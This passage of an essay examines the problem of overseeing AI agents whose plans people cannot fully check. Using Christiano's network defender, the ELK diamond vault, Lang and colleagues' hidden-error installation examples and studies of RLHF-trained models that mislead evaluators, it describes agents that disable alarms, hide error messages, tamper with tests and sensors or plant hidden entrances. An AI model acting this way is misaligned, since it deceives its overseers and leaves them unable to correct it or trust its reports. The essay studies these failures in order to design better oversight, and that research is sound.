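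Christiano pointed to a later post of his, also called "Informed oversight", in which an agent defends a computer system against attackers. The agent gets a high score when it looks to the owner as if there was no attack, so it searches for actions that will make the owner think so. It could stop the attacks, or it could disable whatever would have revealed them. Christiano says an agent whose job is to acquire resources could similarly convince its owner that they have plenty when they have hardly any.

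The owner can record every bit that crosses the network and still miss a harmful side effect. A string of bits means very little to someone who doesn't know what the receiving program will do with it, so a string that looks harmless can cause a lot of trouble.

The network example has higher stakes than the plagiarism example, but it is weaker because Christiano has to assume that the agent understands something the overseer misses. With plagiarism, it is obvious how a less capable agent can know something the overseer doesn't, because it has copied one book out of ten million. Dai asked how the agent in the network example could understand more than an overseer that sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. Christiano answered that training gives the agent a lot of ability to reason about the world, and that it is "very non-obvious" how to guarantee that an overseer studying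 the same data would learn all of it. This is a good reason to worry that the overseer might miss something, but it doesn't establish that it would.

The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues come closer to being both high-stakes and provably hard to detect. But a backdoor does harm only if someone with the secret key wants to use it.

### By-products, means and aims

A defending agent could do harm in three ways, which call for different assumptions about the agent.

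A good plan can cause harm as a by-product. Suppose the agent proposes to block all traffic from a small internet provider because attackers often hijack its customers' computers. This would reduce attacks, but a rural clinic that uses the provider could no longer open its patients' records. The agent predicts the clinic's problem, while the overseer doesn't think of it. The agent gains nothing from harming the clinic, but sparing it would slightly weaken protection against attacks.

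Write $c$ for the points the agent would lose by sparing the clinic, $h$ for the points the overseer would deduct if it noticed the harm, and $p$ for its chance of noticing. The agent spares the clinic only if

$$p\,h > c,$$

whereas the overseer would want it to do so whenever $h > c$. If $c$ is 0.5, $h$ is 4 and $p$ is 5%, the expected deduction is only 0.2 points, so the agent does 4 points of harm to gain half a point. At that rate of detection, it will accept harms up to 20 times as large as what it gains by causing them.

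An agent can also cause harm to get a high score, as when it disables the alarm. An agent that stops 60% of attacks would score 0.6 on average if its owner saw the rest, but 1 if it hid every attack. An agent that could stop every attack would gain nothing by interfering with the alarm, so the incentive to interfere is strongest when the real task is too hard for the agent.

An agent that has picked up goals of its own can also cause harm deliberately. For example, it might leave a hidden entrance in the network for later use. As with the cat pictures, doing this neither raises nor lowers the agent's score.

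| How the harm arises | Why the agent chooses it | Needs a goal besides the score? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By-product of a good plan | Avoiding it would cost points | No |
| Means to a high score | It earns points | No |
| Aim of the agent | It serves another goal | Yes |

Only the hidden entrance requires anything like intent. An agent that cuts off the clinic needs only to predict an effect that its score ignores, and interfering with the alarm may not require even that. Dai imagined a person with an imperfect detector of network attacks, who tries many defences and keeps those that leave the detector quiet. One of these may quiet the detector only by confusing it, in which case the person has deceived themselves without planning to. Learning by trial and error can go wrong in the same way.

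Dai doubted that an agent with harmful aims would survive training. If an agent cares partly about the overseer's approval and partly about something else, a similar agent that cares slightly more about approval should score higher. Continued training should therefore shift the agent towards approval and eventually remove the other aim. The reply was that reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find the best possible agent. Dai's argument also works only if pursuing the other aim lowers the agent's score. If the overseer can't detect the hidden entrance and adding it takes no effort, an agent that adds it scores as well as one that doesn't.

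### Refusing what the overseer does not understand

Dai proposed giving a low score to any action whose rationale the overseer doesn't understand. This would limit the agent to roughly the overseer's level. Dai thought that limit acceptable because Christiano hoped to use iterated amplification, in which copies of a trained agent help form a stronger overseer for the next agent. The stronger overseer could then approve actions that the previous overseer hadn't understood.

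Christiano first answered that the rule would exclude too many useful actions. Some actions may reliably have good results even though finding out why is very hard, and he thinks such regularities may be important to how people act intelligently. The overseer would have to refuse such an action until the overseer became much more capable, and by then the agent would have found more sophisticated actions with the same problem. On another occasion he gave the example of an AI system that justifies its particle accelerator design with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and rule out a large range of things the system could do.

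How much this matters depends on what the unexplained actions are worth. In the earlier example of three plans, the plain one was worth 7 and the one with the hidden merit 8, and many owners would give up one point for a plan they understood. Someone who runs a hospital's network would probably prefer an ordinary defence to a brilliant one they didn't understand. Christiano worries more that developers who refuse such actions will fall behind competitors who accept them. That is a strong argument against relying on everyone to adopt the rule, but a weaker one against using it where the owner can accept being slower.

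Dai then suggested that the overseer could approve an action because it had worked before, without knowing why. Christiano replied that if the overseer accepts the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something the overseer doesn't, such as why the result was worse than it looked. Training on apparent success selects actions for looking successful, but past results can still be good evidence when actions weren't selected that way. For example, doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, but nobody had selected ether for its ability to make operations look successful.

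His second answer was that the rule's meaning is unclear. Any action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't, so actions can't be neatly sorted into understood and not understood. Changing one setting on a network of 1,000 computers, for example, might affect the connection between any two of them. There are 499,500 such pairs, and checking them all at a minute each would take about four working years. A rule that required full understanding would therefore forbid even routine maintenance, while one that accepted partial understanding could allow an action with a harmful effect that the overseer doesn't understand.

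The rule may also reject the wrong plans. The overseer gave the plan with the hidden merit a 5 because it couldn't see the point of it, and gave the plan with the hidden flaw a 9 because everything seemed to be in order. If it refused whatever puzzled it, it would reject the best plan and accept the worst. A participant in the thread made a similar point by imagining an agent that searches for harmful plans that look good and have an ordinary explanation. Such a plan gets past the rule because there is nothing confusing about it. (Dai also suggested asking the agent for its reasons, but an agent has no incentive to volunteer reasons against its own plan.)

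### Judging the plan as one's own

Perhaps the overseer could ask how much it would approve of the action if the idea had been its own. Dai conceded that the overseer would sometimes approve an action with bad effects it hadn't foreseen. But the overseer would make the same mistakes if it made every decision alone, so it was not obvious why adding an agent should make things worse.

According to Christiano, people who make a sophisticated decision themselves usually understand why it works. The two exceptions he allows are decisions found by luck or with a very powerful search. He considers such a search dangerous for the same reason the agent is.

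An agent that searches through many plans can make a bad surprise much more likely, even if the overseer's judgement is no worse. Suppose the overseer badly overrates one plan in every 1,000, and an overrated plan scores higher than any sound one. If the overseer thinks of a single plan and carries it out, the chance of a bad surprise is 0.1%. Now suppose an agent considers many plans and submits the one it expects to score highest. The chance that at least one of them is overrated is 9.5% with 100 plans, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.99% with 10,000. If the agent predicts the scores correctly, it will submit an overrated plan whenever it has considered one.

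This agent may not know that its plan is harmful, since it only has to forecast the score. Dai considered exploiting an overseer's weaknesses a different problem from informed oversight, and the person replying agreed. The distinction affects which remedies could work. The overseer could in principle learn from the agent that the plan will cut off a clinic, but not if the agent knows only that such plans score well.

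Another option is to train the agent to copy what the overseer would have done, instead of scoring the agent's proposals. A perfect copy has no incentive to search for the overseer's mistakes. Christiano agreed that copying would solve the incentive problem, but thought one would still need informed oversight to make sure the trained system had not acquired harmful goals. He prefers scoring because he doubts that a system that only copies could compete with one that can find better actions. MIRI described much the same trade-off in 2016.

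### Whether checking is easier than doing

How often these problems arise depends on how hard it is to check work. Many alignment researchers hope that evaluating something is easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike illustrates this with computer code. People are not very good at finding all the bugs in a program, which is why so much code is buggy. But if a language model points out a suspicious line and gives an input that causes a problem, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it.

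An input that triggers a bug lets a reviewer verify that the code is bad, just as the title of a copied novel lets a reviewer verify plagiarism. Leike compares confirming a bug with finding one. Declaring a program free of bugs is harder, because the reviewer would have to know that the model had not missed or withheld any.

Yudkowsky takes nearly the opposite view in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect powerful AI to end in disaster. He argues that no "pivotal" output, meaning one powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI, is "humanly checkable". A powerful system will consider options that people never think of. Its plans will take effect in a world that people only partly understand, and will rely on facts that people don't know, at the very least that this particular series of actions leads to the result they want. People then can't use their own knowledge to work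 out everything else the actions will do. Yudkowsky adds that people could foresee all the effects of a system's plan only if the system were much weaker than they are in that subject.

To illustrate, he asks what someone from the thirteenth century would make of a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

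The argument is convincing that a person can't foresee every effect of the agent's plan, but the same is true of ordinary plans. To check a plan, a person might only need to rule out the few effects that would be disastrous. People can also check things they could never have produced, such as the factors of a very large number. The thirteenth-century observer could test the machine by switching it on. Trying a plan out is a good way to check it when failure is quick, visible and reversible. Yudkowsky's pivotal outputs may not allow a trial run, and a plan whose harm appears only years later doesn't allow one either.

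Christiano has called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He argues that checking is much easier than doing in almost every area of research and development. For example, recognizing a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, and seeing that general relativity explains the known phenomena is easier than inventing it. Judging a piece of software takes less work than writing it, if the judge can use it and read good explanations and tests. Testing a computer chip or a quantum computer is also far easier than building one.

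Most of Christiano's examples test whether something works, and a demonstration can serve as a short proof that it does. The absence of harmful side effects is more like the originality of a novel, because a single counterexample refutes it and no demonstration can rule out every one. A buyer can test a chip by running programs on it, but would find it much harder to establish that the chip does not also respond to a secret instruction. The examples are therefore better evidence that overseers can recognize benefits than that they can rule out harms.

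Critics also pointed out that mistakes can get past experts even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. Subtle flaws are even more likely in work designed to mislead, as in fraud or espionage.

Christiano answered that people who try their hardest to make hardware that others will consider useful will typically make useful hardware. Making hardware that others wrongly consider useful is possible, but apparently much harder. And if someone argues that the hardware is useless, recognizing a good argument is easier than making the deceptive hardware was.

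This reply is good when doing the job is easier than faking it. In Christiano's oracle game, cheating is far easier than honest work. The network may resemble the game more than it resembles the hardware, because disabling an alarm could well be easier than stopping skilled attackers. His last point also depends on someone finding the argument.

In some cases, checking is clearly harder than doing. It is easy to write a program that is certain to stop eventually, because the programmer can use only simple steps whose behaviour is predictable. Deciding whether an arbitrary program stops can be extremely difficult, and no method works for all programs. Checking is harder because the checker must handle whatever program the author chooses to write. The overseer could, however, require the agent to write only simple programs. Dai's rule would then work well, if such programs are good enough for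 the task.

### Flaws in household goods

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to this issue. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers household objects such as his keyboard, desk and refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed, that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice the flaw, it doesn't affect what they buy, and the maker has no incentive to spend money removing it.

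The maker is in the same position as the agent that cuts off the clinic. Avoiding the harm has a drawback, and the people who give out the rewards don't see the benefit. The typical example in the discussion of the post is a desk, chair and screen that give the user a sore neck. People adjust to the awkward angle without thinking about it, and when their neck hurts later, they have to investigate to find out why.

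Wentworth and Christiano had already argued at length about portable air conditioners with a single hose. These machines blow hot exhaust out of the window, which draws warm outside air into the house. Wentworth argued that ordinary buyers don't realize this, and that if they miss such a simple fault, experts probably miss subtler ones. One participant estimated that the machines are 25% to 30% less efficient than two-hose models. But they do cool the room, and the official ratings probably account for the loss already. In the Netherlands, where people may need the machine for only a few days a year, a cheap, inefficient one could be a sensible purchase. So it isn't clear that the inefficiency is a defect by buyers' standards.

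A commenter who shares much of Christiano's view complained that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim, since "checking is easier than doing" doesn't mean that checking is easy. A refrigerator may have faults that its owner never finds, but building a better one from scratch would be far more work. This seems like a good reason to buy a refrigerator rather than build one, but it is less reassuring for an overseer, who needs checking to be good enough, not just easier than doing the work.

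Refrigerators also came up in connection with NP, the class of questions with a short proof for every "yes". Choosing a refrigerator doesn't fit this description, because nobody can write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one by the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer therefore couldn't verify the right choice even after somebody had found it. A formal proof wouldn't help, since the buyer couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct. Another commenter replied that this isn't a problem in the mathematical sense at all, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is in NP. The practical difficulty remains, because a real overseer may be unable to say exactly what it is estimating, whereas the true value $U(x, y)$ in Christiano's training game is a definite quantity.

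The evidence from household goods is mostly impressions. One commenter reported that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever ideas. Wentworth agrees that one could test the claim, but it would take a lot of work to research many different products in depth.

His conclusion about AI requires much less than a house full of bad products. People can't safely hand over work to a system if their survival depends on it having even one property that is hard to check. The logic is sound, but it doesn't establish whether real systems have such a property. For the network defender, the absence of a hidden entrance is a plausible example.

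### Human evaluators under time pressure

Experiments can show whether training on people's approval favours flaws that people miss. Yudkowsky's list includes a reason to expect that it does. Human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will also learn which mistakes earn high ratings. The raters' systematic errors matter in jessicat's condition for a good score because the agent can predict them.

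*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with a second model that imitates people's ratings. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare what people approved with what was correct.

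For the questions, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters in two ways, one with a reward that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and the other with a reward based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to imitate. Their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the reward depended on whether the model's program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

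They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct judgments. Each task had 250 questions or problems. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training, and none of them saw the same question twice.

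| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rise of 18.3 points |

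Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong. After one of the training runs, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

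Evaluators also make the opposite error and reject work that is correct. The figures in the table's first row allow a rough estimate. Before training, 42.9% of all judgements were wrong, but only 41.0% of the judgements of wrong answers were. The overall rate is an average of the rates for wrong and right answers, so the evaluators must have rejected more than 42.9% of the right ones and approved fewer than 57.1%. After training, they approved 65.1% of the wrong answers. In other words, they approved the trained model's wrong answers more often than the untrained model's right ones. (This assumes that the questions in the last column are typical. The study also counted an evaluator who was exactly 50% confident as rejecting the answer, which makes rejections more common.)

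Both errors affect what an agent learns. If overseers often reject sound work, a correct but awkwardly argued answer can lose to a polished wrong one.

The evaluators' comments gave Wen and colleagues some idea of how the models had become more convincing. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to make consistent arguments that contained subtle causal errors. The programming model wrote less readable programs with fewer common mistakes that people look for. Some of its programs were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote. Nobody had instructed either model to mislead anyone, so the experiment is a good example of models doing harm as a means to a high score.

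But these flaws were detectable. A passage in the first task had about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes could not read it all. Three to five people without a time limit had decided which answer was correct, so people with enough time could find the mistakes. The programs had to pass 34 tests on average, far more than the evaluators tried. The study is therefore closer to the example of the office-cleaning robot, where feedback takes a lot of human time, than to informed oversight. The reward for programs also copied a known weakness of the evaluators, which makes it less surprising that the model learned to exploit it.

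It is also unclear whether the models knew their answers were wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple detector that looks for signs of a flaw in a model's internal activity. The probe had worked on a model that other researchers trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. Given one flawed and one sound output, it would rank them correctly 99.3% of the time. It did no better than chance on the models trained for approval. Those models may have known about their mistakes in a form the probe couldn't read, or they may not have known. Either way, a method's success at detecting planted flaws is poor evidence that it will detect flaws that training produces unintentionally.

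The models were also small, and far weaker than those of 2026. Repeating the study with current models would be more informative about undetectable flaws if the researchers varied the time limit, for example from three minutes to a full day. If the extra approval of wrong answers disappeared with enough time, the problem would be how long careful review takes. If it persisted among experts with unlimited time, training would have produced flaws much closer to those in the thought experiments.

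## Outputs judged without seeing the facts that matter

The evaluators Wen and colleagues hired could have caught the mistakes with more time, because everything they needed was in the passage or the program. Sometimes, though, the overseer never sees the fact that determines whether a result is good, and thinking harder about the output can't make up for that.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example. When ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question, users can give the answer a thumbs up or down without having seen the pages it read, and OpenAI's privacy policy allows the company to train models on that feedback.

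### The sandwich and the rock

Taylor and colleagues give an example of this in another section of their agenda, on how to give a system a goal about the world instead of about its own sensors. The designers want a system to make sure somebody gets lunch. They train it using a camera, a scale, and a person in the room who presses a button whenever there is food.

In state A, the system has put a sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the same weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button. The camera, the scale and the button give the same readings in both states, so a score based on those readings is the same too.

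A further observation would tell A from B. If the system moved the camera, the picture in B would turn out to be flat paper, while the sandwich in A would still look like a sandwich. Taylor and colleagues suggest building on this difference. The system would learn a short numerical description $\varphi(S)$ of every state $S$, chosen so that it predicts future observations well. The designers would put a real sandwich in the room once, call that state $G$, and rate other states by how close their descriptions are to it:

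$$\text{rating}(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2.$$

Because A and B lead to different observations once the camera moves, their descriptions should differ, and B should get a low rating.

In state C, the system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected its inputs to a simulated world that it programmed itself. Whatever it does next, even if it moves the simulated camera, it receives the readings that a real sandwich would have produced, so it can't use those inputs to distinguish C from A. Distinguishing them would require an observation by another route, such as a colleague looking at the table.

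Taylor and colleagues tentatively suggest using the past as well. Just before the simulation takes over, the system could still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so the description of that moment should be far from A's. If descriptions can change only slowly, C's description must be close to that of the moment before, and so also far from A's. For example, if the earlier description is 10 units from A's and descriptions can move at most 1 unit per step, C's is at least 9 units from A's. But after ten steps inside the simulation, the description could have drifted to match A's, so limiting the rate of change alone only delays the confusion. Taylor and colleagues say the idea needs more work.

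They also admit that programming a virtual world is probably harder than making a sandwich. They think a system is more likely to program one when the real task is very difficult, which is also when an agent defending a network gains most by disabling the alarm.

### Same observations, same score

Write $o$ for everything that reaches the overseer and $P(o \mid s)$ for the probability of observing it in situation $s$. If the score depends only on $o$, its average in that situation is

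$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid s] = \sum_o P(o \mid s)\, B(o).$$

Two situations that give every observation the same probability therefore have the same average score. A cleverer overseer can choose a better function $B$, but no $B$ makes the two averages differ. Like a copied text and an identical one written independently, the sandwich and the rock must get the same score, which will be too low for the sandwich or too high for the rock.

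A mathematical discovery might expose the secret message in a cat picture, but it wouldn't help here because there is no difference in the readings to find.

If the observations are nearly but not exactly the same, the overseer can give the real sandwich a slightly higher average score than the rock. For scores between 0 and 1, the two averages can differ by at most the largest gap between the probabilities of the same set of observations in the two situations. If that gap is 2 percentage points, a real sandwich can earn at most 0.02 more than the rock on average. *Can we spot a fake?* (2024) proves a related result about a forger who looks at real data and shifts it slightly. Under certain conditions, every test either flags real data or passes forged data at a rate close to 50% or higher.

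Adding sensors helps only if they respond differently to a real sandwich and a fake one. Suppose each of ten sensors has an independent 50% chance of missing a fake sandwich. All ten would then miss it about once in 1,024 attempts. But if an agent chooses its plan because all ten readings come out right, the sensors' failures are far from independent, and those odds no longer apply.

Hospital monitors pose a similar problem. *IoMT-SecAlarmBench* (2026), a test dataset for connected medical devices, starts from the fact that an abnormal reading can mean that the patient is getting worse, that a sensor has slipped or drifted, or that somebody has injected a false value. Its simulated attackers alter one of two heart signals, both independently, or both consistently. Staff have a reason to check the equipment when the two signals contradict each other, but a consistent attack removes that clue.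 These attackers are outsiders rather than the system under review, but anyone who sees only the readings is in the same position as the overseer in the sandwich example.

### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, look for the missing fact inside the AI system. In their example, an AI system operates a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. People rate the forecast videos, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts they would rate highly.

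Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might keep the diamond safe, while another might let a robber take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway. The videos look the same, so they get the same rating.

Unlike the camera, the predictor may represent the difference between a diamond that is still there and one that has been stolen. To predict correctly that the screen will still show a diamond after a theft, it presumably has to account for the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report such facts. If people could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a truthful answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

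A commenter on *Some hacky ELK ideas* qualifies the claim that the observations are the same. The readings after the tampering can be identical, but some earlier reading must have led the predictor to expect it. The predictor has learned to look for signs that people haven't learned to recognize. Christiano and colleagues' overseer also sees the list of actions, so the vault is only partly a case of missing observations. Someone who sees only the final image lacks the information, while someone with the full record may have it but be unable to interpret it, as with a logical fact.

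The obvious way to get honest answers is to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People would train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the correct answers, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

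| Case | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label from a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | No | No | No | No |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contains only cases like the top two rows, both reporters answer every question correctly, so training doesn't favour either. Adding cases like the bottom row penalises the honest reporter for disagreeing with wrong labels. Ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 easy cases in predictable ways, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches 990.

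Labels can help when they come from someone who knows more than the viewers. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then labels the result truthfully. Suppose a person could think of a hundred software weaknesses. The operator exploits number 9, while the viewers think of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates those viewers gets the answer wrong, but one that imitates a more patient viewer, who checks all hundred, gets it right and still isn't honest. It would fail as soon as the AI system used a weakness that depended on a fact about transistors that no person knew.

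Other proposals were meant to make the dishonest reporter harder to learn. One would reward a reporter whose answers were hard to predict or changed readily with the predictor's internal state, since a simulated viewer's answers might vary less. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a dishonest reporter could still earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a possible world consistent with the video, then answering as if that world were real.

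These are all counterexamples, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case. The counterexamples show that good performance on human labels doesn't guarantee honesty, but not that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Imitating a person's mistakes requires a model of that person, which could be more or less complicated than a translation.

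In 2021 the Alignment Research Center was optimistic that by the end of 2022 it would either make significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem is hard. In the more recent *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the center still describes telling "make the world good" from "make the user think the world is good" as a real technical problem. The researcher also writes that nobody has turned the center's hope of detecting when a model's results look good for the wrong reasons into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that this work is mostly set aside for now.

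### An installation with the errors hidden

The vault example depends on guesses about what future systems will know, but missing observations can already distort scores in much simpler cases. Suppose an agent has to install some software and succeeds 60% of the time. The overseer sees only the log. A failed installation puts an error message in the log unless the agent runs it with errors hidden, in which case the log is always clean.

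If a clean log scores $s$ and an error scores $e$, openness earns $0.6s + 0.4e$ on average and hiding earns $s$. Hiding therefore wins whenever

$$s > 0.6s + 0.4e, \quad\text{that is, whenever } s > e.$$

The 60% drops out. As long as the installation sometimes fails, any overseer that prefers a clean log to an error rewards hiding.

Well-calibrated scores don't solve this. Suppose a working installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth 0, and 60% of installations work. If the overseer learns that agents always hide their errors, it can lower the score for a clean log to 0.6, which is right on average. But an agent that leaves errors visible produces a clean log only 60% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, while an agent that hides them earns 0.6. If the overseer sees only the log, it can remove the advantage of hiding errors only by scoring an error at least as high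 as a clean log, and agents would then gain nothing by making the installation work.

If the overseer can also see the command that the agent ran, a clean log from an open installation scores 1 because it proves that the installation worked. A clean log from a hidden installation scores 0.6, the probability that it worked.

| What the overseer does | Openness earns | Hiding earns |
| --- | --- | --- |
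| Takes every clean log for a success | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Sees only the log, and assumes that agents hide errors | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Sees the log and the command | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sees both, and deducts 0.2 for hiding | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With the command in view, hiding has no advantage, and even a small deduction makes openness the better choice. The overseer still can't tell whether any particular hidden installation worked. But the agent didn't know that either when it chose the command. The overseer only had to learn what the agent knew at the time, as the argument for well-informed overseers requires. (The record of commands must of course come from somewhere that the agent can't edit.)

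### People who see only the log

Lang and colleagues analyse a more detailed version of this example, in which an agent learns from human feedback. The agent can see everything, while the person giving feedback sees a log and forms a belief about what happened. When comparing two logs $o$ and $o'$, the person estimates the value $V$ of each under that belief and prefers $o$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(V(o) - V(o'))}},$$

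where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. With $\beta = 1$ and an advantage of 2 points, the person picks the better-looking log 88% of the time. The standard training method assumes that people see everything, so it mistakes the estimated value for the true one. Given unlimited comparisons, it produces the behaviour that looks best to the person.

In the example, the agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that depends on them. It earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 more for installing CUDA. If it tries to install CUDA and fails, it loses 5 points, or slightly more if it hides the failure (6 in the table below). Hiding suppresses only error messages here, so a successful installation still appears in the log. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the person can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The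 table applies Lang and colleagues' formulas to two cases. "Suspicion" is the probability that the person assigns to a hidden failure.

| Plan | 60% chance of success: true value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | 10% chance of success: true value | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Install CUDA openly | 5.0 | 5.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors hidden | 4.6 | 5.8 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
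| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

When CUDA has a 60% chance of installing, the agent should try to install it and leave any errors visible. But a person with 50% suspicion trains the agent to hide errors, and the suspicion would have to exceed five in six to prevent this. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, where the agent looks better than it would if it behaved in the best way, because people overestimate it more.

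A different failure occurs when the person judging the agent is highly suspicious. When CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious person takes stopping as a sign of a hidden failure, so the agent learns to try installing CUDA anyway, where the person can see the attempt. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that an agent gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

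Their main theorem says that if the log depends only on what happened, with no randomness, and training prefers a behaviour that isn't truly the best, then that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. For any behaviour,

$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}.$$

Training prefers behaviour with a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best behaviour. Apparent value minus true value is therefore larger, which means either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. This makes the theorem very general, but it doesn't predict which failure will occur or how large it will be. It also describes the end point of ideal training, which a real system may not reach.

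Lang and colleagues then ask whether training could work if the designers knew exactly what the person believes on seeing each log, and they find that it sometimes could. In their second example, an agent can install NumPy, a Python package, and the log shows nothing whether the installation succeeds or the agent never tries. An overly trusting person trains the agent to skip the installation, while an overly suspicious one trains it to produce a long report that nobody wants to read. If the designers know the person's beliefs in this example, they can recover the person's true preferences from the comparisons.

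In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was prepared to hide errors, so the person's choices reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. A system learning from those choices could conclude that people highly value success by an agent prepared to hide errors, and no comparison would contradict it. The rule about identical observations therefore also limits what a system can learn about human preferences.

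Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in four settings, two for each example. The standard method chose the wrong behaviour in all four. A method that took the person's beliefs into account chose correctly in three. In one of those three, the theory had left the answer open, and they attribute the success to luck. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept, and the settings are tiny.

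Lang and colleagues also list some unrealistic assumptions. Real people don't calculate expected values or form beliefs about everything that happened on a computer. They argue that real feedback is likely to go wrong at least as badly as their idealized kind. This seems fair for the failures, but the same assumptions make their remedy look easier than it would be, because someone would have to find out what people believe.

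*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) addresses that difficulty. In its example, a robot hand only seems to grasp a ball, and a person who believes it did gives it a good rating. Human evaluators made much the same mistake with a simulated robot hand in 2017. If the designers knew what the person believed, they could treat the rating as approval of grasping the ball rather than of what the hand actually did. The paper represents a belief as a list of how strongly each of a set of features seems to be present, so nobody has to model a person's opinion about every detail. The work is theoretical, and using it would still require a reliable way to find out which features people think they see.

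### Tampered measurements

Researchers have also tested whether the knowledge assumed in the vault example is present. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where a system makes several measurements look good without achieving the result they are meant to measure. For example, a programming model might alter the tests for its code so that they always pass. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the evaluator's intent, not the model's, to judge whether such loopholes spoil a test of an AI model.

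Roger and colleagues represented the vault in thousands of short Python programs. Each program begins with a list, the vault, that contains an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber then take several actions, and three measurements check the greatest shine and the greatest hardness among the objects in the vault, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of equal hardness remains. The protector has also rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description, so all three measurements come out as if the diamond were still there.

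The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text of the program. They then tried to turn it into a detector of missing diamonds, telling it where the diamond really was only for a "trusted" set of easy programs without tampering. They measured success by how often a detector ranked a program with a real diamond above one with a faked result, so guessing would score 50%.

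The method that worked best on most of the datasets uses examples of failed tampering, such as when someone hacks only one of two cameras and the pictures don't match. Roger and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to distinguish trusted programs from programs whose measurements were inconsistent with one another. They then applied it to programs where every measurement looked good, hoping that successful tampering would resemble failed tampering.

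They repeated the tests on three other sets of texts:

| What the texts describe | What the detector should find out | How the classifier for tampering did |
| --- | --- | --- |
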